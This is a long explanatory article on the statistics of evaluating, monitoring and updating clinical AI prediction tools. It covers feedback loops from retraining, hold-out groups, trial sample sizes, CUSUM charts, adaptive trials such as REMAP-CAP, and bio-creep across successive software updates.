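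A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold during the same period. Someone who scores 61 is hardly more ill than someone who scores 59, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design to study alerts from the same Epic score in 9,938 patients on four general medicine units of one hospital. The alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a composite endpoint of rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest.

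That deals much better with differences between patients, though the result applies only to patients near the threshold. It also can't be compared directly with the New Jersey result. In the 2024 study, the alert prompted the ward's nurses and doctors to act together, and a rapid response call counted as a failure. In New Jersey, the alert went to the rapid response team, and more calls were part of the plan. Under the 2024 endpoint, the extra calls alone could have made the New Jersey system look harmful even though it saved lives.

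Earlier research on rapid response teams also suggests caution about before-and-after studies. ILCOR, an international body that reviews evidence on resuscitation, lists 56 non-randomised studies of such teams. In 25 of them, cardiac arrests fell significantly, but the results were not adjusted for other changes. In another study that ILCOR reviewed, an apparent benefit disappeared after adjustment for time trends and for similarities between patients treated in the same place (adjusted odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.48).

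A randomised trial of a different warning system was more encouraging. The trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a program that analyses nurses' notes and records as they write them. With the program, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This makes it more believable that alerts, including the ones in New Jersey, can save lives. It doesn't show that the Epic score does, because the program used different information and the staff may have responded differently.

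A hospital group that can't install a system everywhere at once could get much better evidence, at little extra cost, by randomizing the order in which its hospitals receive it. RWJBarnabas introduced its alerts at one hospital, then at three more, then at the rest. If that order had been random, researchers could have compared hospitals with and without the alerts in the same months, and a general fall in deaths would have shown up in both groups.

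## How the system's advice changes the outcomes it learns from

If alerts like the ones in New Jersey do save lives, they also change the records that developers will use to train the next version. Patients who would have died are recorded as survivors, and an ordinary outcome field doesn't show that the alert saved them.

### How a successful alert disappears

Suppose the invented hospital adds an alert to the sepsis adviser. A prediction model estimates each patient's risk of dying by day 90. If the risk is above 20%, the program messages a senior doctor, who comes at once and starts treatment early. The model flags 400 of the year's 1,000 patients. Without early treatment, 30% of the flagged patients would die. Early treatment halves their death rate to 15%.

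| | Nobody sees the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 400 flagged patients | 120 (30%) | 60 (15%) |
| Deaths among the 600 others | 80 (13%) | 80 (13%) |
| Share of alerts followed by a death | 30% | 15% |
| Share of deaths that had an alert | 60% | 43% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The alert saves 60 lives, but saving them makes it look much less accurate. The usual check compares each alert with the patient's outcome, so it counts a flagged patient as a false alarm if early treatment prevented their death. The records contain 340 flagged survivors, and nobody can tell which 60 the alert saved and which 280 would have lived anyway.

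The developers then retrain the model on that year's records. Only 15% of these patients died that year, so the new version puts them below the threshold and sends no alert. Doctors go back to starting treatment later, and 120 of the patients (30%) die the next year. Retraining on that year's records restores the alert. Training on all the years together only delays the problem, because the average death rate over one year without alerts and three years with them is 18.75%, which is also below the threshold.

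The 15% figure is correct for patients who get the alert. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient early needs to know the risk without early treatment. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) interpret a risk score similarly in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, as the risk under typical care without the model.

The more a model's alerts help patients, the more they distort its measured accuracy. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and its measured share of correct alerts about 65% too low. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*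 that doctors may then lose trust in a model that is working.

When doctors follow the adviser's dose recommendations, the new records will also contain very little evidence of any mistake in the advice. Suppose doctors used to give an early vasopressor to 100 of every 200 similar patients, and they give it to 190 once the adviser recommends it. The next version has only 10 patients from whom to learn what happens without the drug, and a doctor had some reason to withhold it from each of them (confounding by indication again).

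### When a forecast of death leads to the death

A prediction can also make itself come true. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old who remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctor and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but nobody can find out whether the prediction was wrong, because he would have died after the withdrawal either way.

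A model that retrains on the deaths of patients who were denied treatment because of its predictions can predict lower and lower chances of survival. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital's data can't show this because none of them receive it.

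*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often doctors' forecasts might be wrong in this way. It studied 2,391 patients who were unconscious after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or because their organs failed or their heart stopped again. The study excluded patients whose own advance instructions were the only reason for stopping. A group of three or four specialists reviewed each death and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

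| Chance of recovery | At least one specialist thought it was this high | All of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every patient to whom even one specialist in the group gave a 1% chance of recovery. On the other hand, the specialists knew that these patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* is more reassuring, since it describes patients whose doctors continued life support despite poor test results, and none of these patients made an unexpected late recovery. But those doctors usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so the result offers little reassurance about a program that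 gives its forecast on the first day.

Trials try to keep forecasts from influencing outcomes by delaying the forecasts and limiting what the forecasting doctor knows and recommends. In the protocol for TEMP-CARE, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors wait at least 72 hours before making a formal forecast. The doctor who makes it doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support. For programs that learn, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would reduce the effect of those forecasts on what the program learns, but it leaves less data to learn from. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative, because patients whom doctors kept treating despite a bad forecast probably had something in their favour.

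### Accurate models that harm patients

A harmful model can even appear to improve after a hospital installs it, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because their outlook is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the wrong patients.

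Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When the centre treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, the first group does just as well, but only 20 of the second group survive that long. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71, so anyone who monitored only AUROC would think the model had improved.

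The proof covers a deliberately simple case:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one characteristic that the model uses each have only two values.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or nobody.
- Afterwards, they treat only the patients on one side of a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so the change in AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse.

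| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row. The sepsis alert is in the last row because no patients got the early visit before the alert was introduced. The alert saved lives, which lowered its AUROC.

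Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a hospital installs a model, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether an untested model did harm, not for approving new models. But in their numerical experiments, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC even with treatment effects of ordinary size. It seems safe to conclude that a rise in accuracy after installation is not, by itself, evidence that patients benefited.

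A second result is that if a model is well calibrated both before and after installation, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A well-calibrated model that every doctor ignored would stay well calibrated. At the cancer centre, checking calibration would at least have revealed a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 20%, and the centre would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

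### Retraining, and several models at once

In 2023 Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tested retraining on a larger scale in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. Using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they simulated doctors responding to a model's predictions. They varied how often the doctors followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. Because they held sensitivity at 90%, the damage to a model showed up as lower specificity, or more false alarms.

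| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model that predicts death, once, after doctors have used it | Loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Build a model that predicts death after doctors have used one that predicts kidney injury | Loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Suppose 800 of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients survive. A model with a specificity of 60% raises 320 false alarms a year. If its specificity then falls by 39%, to about 37%, it raises about 507.

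The second scenario shows that a hospital can spoil the data for a model it hasn't built yet. Warnings about kidney injury also lead doctors to prevent some deaths, so patients with early signs of kidney trouble look safer in the records than they would without the warnings.

Models trained on the later data did worse than the original in all three scenarios, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). This favors leaving a model alone, but one that is never updated will go out of date as patients and treatments change. Vaid and colleagues found no update method that worked in every setting. They also acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much good it will do, so the simulation can't show how large the losses would be in practice.

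*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4 of SPARRA, a Scottish risk score. General practitioners could already see version 3 and might have acted on it, so version 3 may have influenced the records.

In a real hospital, this effect is hard to tell from others. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. For a year, the hospital had to screen about 19 patients to find one true case. That number jumped to 136 after the hospital started using the model on a much broader group of patients, but among the original group it was still 22. With another model, readmissions may have started to fall below the number predicted, which could mean either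 that care had improved or that the model was going out of date. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed, which nobody had retrained, lost accuracy mainly when workflows changed.

Research since 2023 has mostly been theory and simulation. It makes a strong case that retraining can remove a useful alert, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Recording the advice and modelling the response

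The simplest remedy is to record, for each patient, which version of the system was running, what it advised, whether anyone saw the advice and what they did. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. Chislett and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Much of the UK health service lacks the computer systems to do it, and a surgeon who has seen a risk score often can't say how much it influenced the decision to operate.

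Even with good records, flagged patients who went untreated can be a misleading comparison group. Suppose doctors ignore 40 of the 400 sepsis alerts because those patients look well, and 4 of the 40 die. Their death rate is 10%, a third of the true risk for flagged patients without early treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) rejects such "natural" comparison groups as insufficient.

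Another option is to include the treatment in the model. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding it as just another input can make things worse, because confounding by indication can make treatment look like a sign of danger. A better method, prediction under intervention, estimates a patient's risk under a stated treatment plan. The doctor needs this estimate, but estimates from hospital records are subject to the same confounding.

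Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for checking a model already in use. For the share of alerts followed by a death, it is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the alerts on the overall death rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

The sepsis alert flags 40% of patients and lowers the overall death rate by 6 percentage points, from 20% to 14%. The corrected share is 15 − (−6 ÷ 0.4) = 30%, which is right. But the hospital has to know how much early treatment lowers risk. If it believed that treatment lowered a flagged patient's risk by only 5 points instead of 15, the corrected share would be 20%, and the alert would still disappear. The method worked well in simulations, but it handles only one prediction per patient and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

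### Patients whose doctors don't see the advice

The most direct way to learn what happens without an alert is to keep a hold-out group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's output. These doctors can still give any treatment they choose, including early treatment. Developers retrain the model only on this group, so it keeps estimating patients' risk when there is no alert.

If the hospital withheld the sepsis alert for 100 randomly chosen patients a year, the model would have flagged about 40 of them, and 12 of those would die instead of 6. From those 40 patients, the hospital would estimate the risk of death at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%, which is too wide to rule out a risk below the alert threshold. Withholding the alert for 200 patients would narrow the interval to about 21% to 41%, but would raise the number of extra deaths from 6 to 12 a year.

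The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that doctors should use any information that would help a patient, and the group denies some patients that benefit for the sake of others. Chislett and colleagues consider three ways to choose the group. Random selection gives the best data but is done without the patients' consent. Volunteers consent, but they differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work poorly for everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals or districts keeps care equal within each one but makes care depend on where patients live. If being in the group could directly harm a patient, even consent may not justify it.

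One reply is that most such systems haven't been shown to benefit patients. Tight blood sugar control seemed good for patients until a trial compared it with a looser target. Few AI devices have been tested in trials that measure patients' outcomes, so we don't know whether patients in a hold-out group miss a benefit or avoid harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign some clinicians, teams or hospitals to use the model.

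This reply is convincing for a new alert, but it gets weaker as evidence of benefit accumulates. A hold-out group is most useful for retraining when an alert works very well, because such an alert distorts the records most, but withholding it also does the most harm. Chislett and colleagues answer that without a hold-out group the score gets worse for everybody. But if a trial had shown that the sepsis alert halves deaths, it would be hard to defend hiding it from patients with a 30% risk of dying in order to keep a model up to date. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* accepts that where nobody may go without a score, the hospital must use a worse one.

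A compromise is to randomise only the borderline alerts, much as Joshi and colleagues suggest for doses that a doctor considers equally acceptable. The hospital could send every alert for a predicted risk above 26%, send none below 14%, and decide at random in between. At first this wouldn't affect the 400 flagged patients, whose predicted risk is 30%. If retraining lowered their predicted risk to 15%, they would fall within the randomised range, and about 200 would still get the alert. By the end of the follow-up, about 30 of those 200 would have died, compared with 60 of the 200 who didn't get it. The developers could then see that the alert was still needed, and the mistake would have caused about 30 extra deaths, instead of the 60 expected if all 400 patients had lost the alert.

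This safeguard fails if the treatment is very effective. If early treatment cut deaths from 30% to 6%, retraining would move these patients' predicted risk from above the borderline range to below it. The system would stop issuing alerts for them, and there would be no comparison group to reveal the error. The developers therefore also need a rule that no retrained version may drop an alert for a group of patients until someone has checked how many of them got early treatment because of it.

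## How much evidence should be required before a change

Four hundred patients are enough to show that the sepsis alert works, because early treatment halves their death rate. Few revisions will have so large an effect. A version of the adviser that recommends slightly less fluid might lower the death rate from 20% to 18%. That would save 20 lives a year at the invented hospital, but the yearly number of deaths can vary by more than that by chance.

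Statisticians estimate the number of patients a trial needs in each group with this formula:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. By convention *z*₁ is 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of announcing a difference when the versions are equally good. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 20% to 18%,

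*n* = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,030

So the trial needs about 12,000 patients, or 12 years of the hospital's admissions. The developers retrain the adviser every year, so they would have replaced both versions long before the trial ended.

| Fall in deaths | Patients per group | One hospital | Twenty hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 | 2 years | 1 month |
| 20% to 18% | 6,000 | 12 years | 7 months |
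| 20% to 19% | 24,600 | 49 years | 2½ years |

Each figure needs another 90 days for the last patients' outcomes. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

### What pooling costs

Twenty hospitals make the trial feasible, but they differ. One may set day 0 at arrival and another at admission to intensive care. Doctors may follow the system's advice for 80% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another.

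Randomly assigning each patient to the old or new version gives every hospital its own comparison group, so differences between hospitals don't bias the result. But the result is an average. Suppose the new version lowers the death rate by 3 percentage points at 15 hospitals and raises it by 1 point at the other five. The trial's estimate, an average fall of 2 points, is correct, yet five hospitals then install a version that harms their patients. With only about 600 patients each, none of the five could detect the harm from its own data.

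If a trial randomly assigns versions to whole hospitals, the differences between hospitals matter much more. Suppose hospitals' underlying death rates typically lie about 4 percentage points from the average. Two randomly chosen sets of ten hospitals would then typically differ by almost 2 points before installing either version, and adding patients at each hospital wouldn't reduce that difference. Having each hospital switch between versions several times, in a random order, would help.

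Pooled trials can also contain fewer useful comparisons than their size suggests. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes a trial of the steroid hydrocortisone at 101 centres. Only 70 of them offered both hydrocortisone and standard care, and these supplied 455 of the 658 patients.

In their 2022 article on monitoring, Feng and colleagues expect hospitals and manufacturers to share the work of updating. The hospital would make local adjustments, and the manufacturer would make larger revisions that need data from many sites. Feng and colleagues also want an independent body to run the monitoring, because a manufacturer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product.

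### The smallest gain and the largest loss

The difference in the formula should be the smallest worthwhile benefit, meaning the least improvement that would justify the trouble and risk of changing. A new version may have undiscovered faults, and doctors have to learn how it behaves. If patients and clinicians decide that saving one more life per 100 patients is enough to justify the change, the trial should be able to detect a fall in mortality of 1 percentage point. Researchers with only 1,800 patients may be tempted to plan for a 5-point fall instead. A trial that size could easily miss a real benefit of 2 points, and a manager could then mistake the result for proof that the new version has no benefit.

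A revision might be meant to eliminate an expensive blood test, for example, rather than to save more lives. The hospital then wants to know that patients do no worse, so it needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance it will accept as "no worse". The new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra deaths lies below the margin.

Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence than showing that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. After two years, with 1,000 patients and 200 deaths in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from 3.5 points better to 3.5 points worse. The new version could therefore be causing 35 extra deaths a year. If the margin is 1 point, a version exactly as good as the old one needs about 25,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing. Even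 that margin would allow almost ten extra deaths a year, so whoever sets it should explain what patients get in return.

### Looking before the end

Hospitals check for patient deaths during long trials, but each check is another opportunity for a striking result to occur by chance. If two versions are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check includes data from earlier patients. Ten checks of the accumulating data give about 19%.

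Group sequential methods correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. Two common versions, each named after the statisticians who proposed it, keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%:

| Check | *p*-value needed, Pocock | *p*-value needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

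Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but it raises the maximum trial size by about 23%, or nearly 2,800 patients here. The O'Brien–Fleming rule adds only about 3%, because it is almost impossible to satisfy at the first check. For the adviser, O'Brien–Fleming seems better for declaring a benefit, but it would be a poor rule for detecting harm, because a hospital shouldn't need a *p*-value of 0.000005 before taking possible harm seriously.

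### Adding up deaths on a chart

After a new version goes into general use, the hospital can track deaths patient by patient on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. A simple chart for the adviser keeps a running total that starts at 0, rises 3 points for each death, falls 1 point for each survivor, and never goes below 0. At a death rate of 20%, the total tends to fall by an average of 0.2 points per patient. At 30%, it tends to rise by the same amount. The hospital chooses a limit and investigates when the total reaches it.

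| Limit | Average wait for a false alarm (20% die) | Average wait if 22% die | Average wait if 30% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 555 patients | 300 patients | 70 patients |
| 30 points | 2,650 patients | 960 patients | 118 patients |

With a limit of 30, the hospital gets a false alarm about once every two and a half years and usually detects a rise in mortality to 30% within a couple of months' admissions, plus the 90-day wait for outcomes. But a rise to 22%, which means 20 extra deaths a year, takes almost a year of admissions to trigger an alarm. A lack of alarms is therefore good evidence against a large rise in mortality, but it does little to rule out a small, steady one.

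The chart also assumes that 20% is the right rate to expect. If winter brings older patients with pneumonia, the total will climb whatever the adviser does. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling such known variation and charting what is left over. They also simulate three charts that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. If the charts were independent, about one set in seven would give a false alarm, so a hospital that adds charts has to raise the limits to keep the overall false-alarm rate from rising.

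A monitoring alarm doesn't show what caused it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* separates monitoring from studies that estimate cause and effect, and proposes a protocol for when a monitoring signal should lead to such a study.

### A trial that changes as results arrive

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, uses repeated checks much more extensively. It has recruited more than 13,000 patients from more than 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. Researchers can add treatments, drop them, and change the share of patients who receive each one.

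REMAP-CAP's *Statistical Analysis Appendix* (2019) defines the primary endpoint as death from any cause within 90 days. Once enough results exist, statisticians analyse them every month, using only patients who entered at least 90 days earlier. Their Bayesian model combines stated starting assumptions with the results to calculate the probability that each treatment is the best.

A treatment's share of new patients is then proportional to

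√(probability that it is best ÷ (patients already given it + 1))

If two treatments have been given to equal numbers of patients and one is 90% likely to be the best, it gets three-quarters of the next patients. No treatment's share may fall below 10%. When a treatment is at least 99% likely to be the best and at least 250 patients have received it, the researchers declare it superior and give it to all patients of that type. Two treatments count as equivalent when the odds ratio between them is at least 90% likely to lie between 1/1.2 and 1.2.

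A trial can also have a futility rule, which sets when to stop testing a treatment that is unlikely to help enough. *Corticosteroids in immunocompromised ICU patients with pneumonia* reports that the researchers stopped testing hydrocortisone under such a rule because it had less than a 5% probability of cutting deaths by more than a fifth.

For COVID-19, the trial switched its endpoint to organ-support-free days up to day 21, which gave faster answers. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Derde, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports one completed comparison. The first patient entered in March 2020. In November, tocilizumab, a drug that dampens inflammation, crossed the threshold for superiority over the control group, which received no such drug, and the researchers closed that group. The trial assigned 972 patients to tocilizumab and 418 to the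 control group. Patients had a median of 7 organ-support-free days with tocilizumab and 0 in the control group, and the probability that tocilizumab was better was 99.8%.

However, the odds ratio for a better outcome shrank from 1.87 at the analysis that triggered the decision to 1.46 in the final report. Some shrinkage is normal, since a treatment is more likely to cross a threshold when chance has inflated its estimated benefit. The final estimate also depends partly on a statistical adjustment for changes over time, because more than half of the tocilizumab patients entered after the control group had closed.

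A result that meets a threshold can also fall below it as more data arrive, so it should not be treated as permanent. In April 2021 tocilizumab and a similar drug, sarilumab, met the rule for equivalence. With the full data, the probability of equivalence was 84.9%, below the 90% required, although Derde and colleagues still describe the two drugs as equivalent. Even so, the decision to use either one seems reasonable.

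The hydrocortisone result shows how much such rules depend on the choice of endpoint. Survival at 90 days was 85% with hydrocortisone and 90.2% without it, and the probability of harm was between 84% and 91%. Yet patients on hydrocortisone had more organ-support-free days, with an 85.4% probability that the drug was better on that measure. With only 122 patients in the control group, about 12 of whom died, neither result is firm. CAPE COD, a separate trial of hydrocortisone in severe pneumonia, found fewer deaths with the drug (6.2% against 11.9% at 28 days).

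### When to go back to the old version

Another REMAP-CAP comparison ended on weaker evidence. Lawler, Derde and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor and angiotensin receptor blocker initiation*, tested two kinds of blood-pressure drug in COVID-19. The investigators stopped enrolment over safety concerns. Among critically ill patients, 71.9% and 70.0% of those given the drugs survived to leave hospital, compared with 78.8% of the control group. The final probabilities that the drugs reduced organ-support-free days were 94.9% and 95.4%, short of the 99% the trial requires to declare a treatment superior.

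Twenty deaths from installing a bad version are no worse for the patients than twenty deaths from failing to install a good one, so it isn't obvious that a hospital should need less evidence of harm to stop a new version than evidence of benefit to install it. The argument for this difference depends on what people know about the two versions. The old version has a record, while the new one may have faults that haven't shown up yet. Many revisions also turn out to do little, so a promising early result is often luck. And if the hospital stops a good version by mistake, it can test that version again.

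These reasons weaken with time. Once a version has treated 5,000 patients well, it has the better record, and withdrawing it is itself a risky change.

For a newly installed version of the adviser, reasonable rollback triggers might be:

- a CUSUM alarm for deaths
- a 90% probability, at a planned check, that the new version has the higher death rate
- a serious injury after the program advised a dose far outside what doctors normally give

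The first and third call for an immediate return to the old version while someone investigates, and the second calls for withdrawal. A 90% threshold lets the hospital react quickly, but it will sometimes remove a harmless version by chance, especially if the hospital checks often. The old version also has to be ready to run. If a laboratory has since changed how it reports lactate, going back may cause new errors.

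### A series of "no worse" updates

A hospital can follow all these rules and still end up with a worse adviser. Suppose 22% of patients die without an adviser and 18% die with the first version. The hospital accepts each new version if its death rate is less than 1 percentage point higher than the previous version's. If each update raises the death rate by half a point, large enough trials will correctly show that every update meets this standard. After eight updates, the death rate is back at 22%.

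Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline caused by a series of changes that each seem acceptable. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, where the danger is greater because updates are quick and inexpensive to make. A new version passed if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 percentage points worse than the comparison version's and at least one was better. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between versions. Each update looked like a fair exchange, but every two updates in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

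When the rule compared each proposed update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Comparing each proposal with the fixed original instead kept both close to 0.78.

Comparing each update with the original version failed in the second simulation. The original was poor, with both measures at about 0.70, and the proposed updates improved for a while and then swung between better and worse. Almost any update was acceptable compared with the original, so the rule approved about 42 of them and the software finished at 0.749. It finished at 0.801 when updates were compared with the latest version instead. Comparing with a fixed original keeps software from falling far below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

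Feng, Emerson and Simon did better by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. They also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any stretch of 15 rounds, so each new test uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. Under this rule, the first simulation finished at about 0.78 and the second at 0.799. The rule slows approval, so when every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753, compared with 0.790 when every update was approved immediately.

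The method assumes that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the method's average specificity was 0.687, worse than the 0.711 from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon themselves doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

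They also exclude software that recommends treatment and is judged on patients' outcomes, such as the sepsis adviser. Creep can still occur there, but the remedy is much harder to carry out. Developers can compare five old diagnostic models by running them on the same new scans, but a patient can receive only one version's treatment, so every old treatment model would need thousands of patients of its own. A more practical rule for the adviser would be to keep the best version so far as the benchmark and cap the total loss allowed across all later updates. The benchmark should change only when a new version is proven better, because a series of "no worse" results could otherwise lower it too.

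### Harm to a small group

Even a real improvement can hide harm. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have weakened immune systems, and a new version changes the yearly deaths like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened immune system (60) | 18 (30%) | 24 (40%) |
| Everyone else (940) | 182 (19.4%) | 156 (16.6%) |
| All patients (1,000) | 200 (20%) | 180 (18%) |

The overall result is good, but six more people in the small group die each year. Detecting a rise in the death rate from 30% to 40% takes about 350 patients in each arm of a comparison. With 60 patients in the small group a year, that would take about 12 years, as long as for the whole hospital, even though the difference is five times as large. Twenty such hospitals pooling their data could do it in seven months.

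Real trials have the same gap. In CAPE COD, only about 6% of patients had suppressed immune systems, too few to show whether hydrocortisone is safe for them. The evidence suggests that steroids reduce deaths among pneumonia patients on average, but *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* reports that guidelines disagree about whom to treat. A European-led guideline from 2023 limits steroids to patients with septic shock, while newer American guidelines recommend them more widely.

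It is better to name a few subgroups beforehand for a medical reason than to check every possible one. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and the new version has no effect in any of them, they have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. REMAP-CAP does something like this for shock. Its model estimates whether each treatment works differently in patients with and without shock, and the researchers can declare a treatment superior in one group while still testing it in the other.

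For a group too small to study, the hospital could keep the old version's advice until pooled data are available. This is sensible if the old version has a decent record with such patients. Often nobody has tested the old version on them either, and then there is no more evidence for keeping its advice than for switching to the new version's.

### Waiting for proof, or acting on a good chance

Suppose that after two years the trial has 1,000 patients in each group, with 200 deaths under the old version and 180 under the new one. The difference is far from statistically significant. If the hospital started with no view about which version was better, the probability that the new version is better would be about 87%.

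One side argues for switching now. If the new version does lower deaths to 18%, a full trial would give the old one to 6,000 patients, and 120 of them would die who would otherwise have lived. On this view, the 5% level is only a convention, and a patient would rather have the treatment that is 87% likely to be better.

Those who favor a higher standard of evidence point out that the 87% depends on the starting assumption. If most past revisions changed the death rate by less than a point in either direction, then given the same results, the new version is only about 71% likely to be better, with an expected gain of about half a point. Developers also choose what to submit, and if they can try again every year, a low standard will eventually lead to a bad version being approved. After a switch there is no comparison group, so the hospital may never find out that the new version is bad.

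Changing the allocation during a trial, as REMAP-CAP allows, may be a compromise, but it requires more patients. If three-quarters of patients get the version that seems better, the trial needs about a third more patients for the same power, or 16,000 instead of 12,000. If the early lead was real, 4,000 of them get the worse version. If the lead was luck and the favoured version is actually worse, 12,000 get it, twice as many as with equal groups. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation* calls changing the allocation one of the most controversial features of adaptive trials. RECOVERY, a large trial of COVID-19 treatments, kept its allocation fixed.

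Making trials faster is a more promising way to reduce the conflict. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* describes trials that run inside the hospital's record system, so that a doctor ordering treatment can choose to have it randomised. Such a trial can enrol most eligible patients, including those who arrive at night after research staff have gone home.

For the adviser, 20 hospitals working this way could have their answer in about ten months, so the case for switching early would be weak. A hospital on its own can't get proof in any useful time. It seems defensible for that hospital to act on a probability of 80% or 90% if the change is small, easy to reverse and within the range of doses doctors already use, provided the hospital keeps giving some patients the old version at random. A version that departs sharply from normal care should wait for the larger trial.

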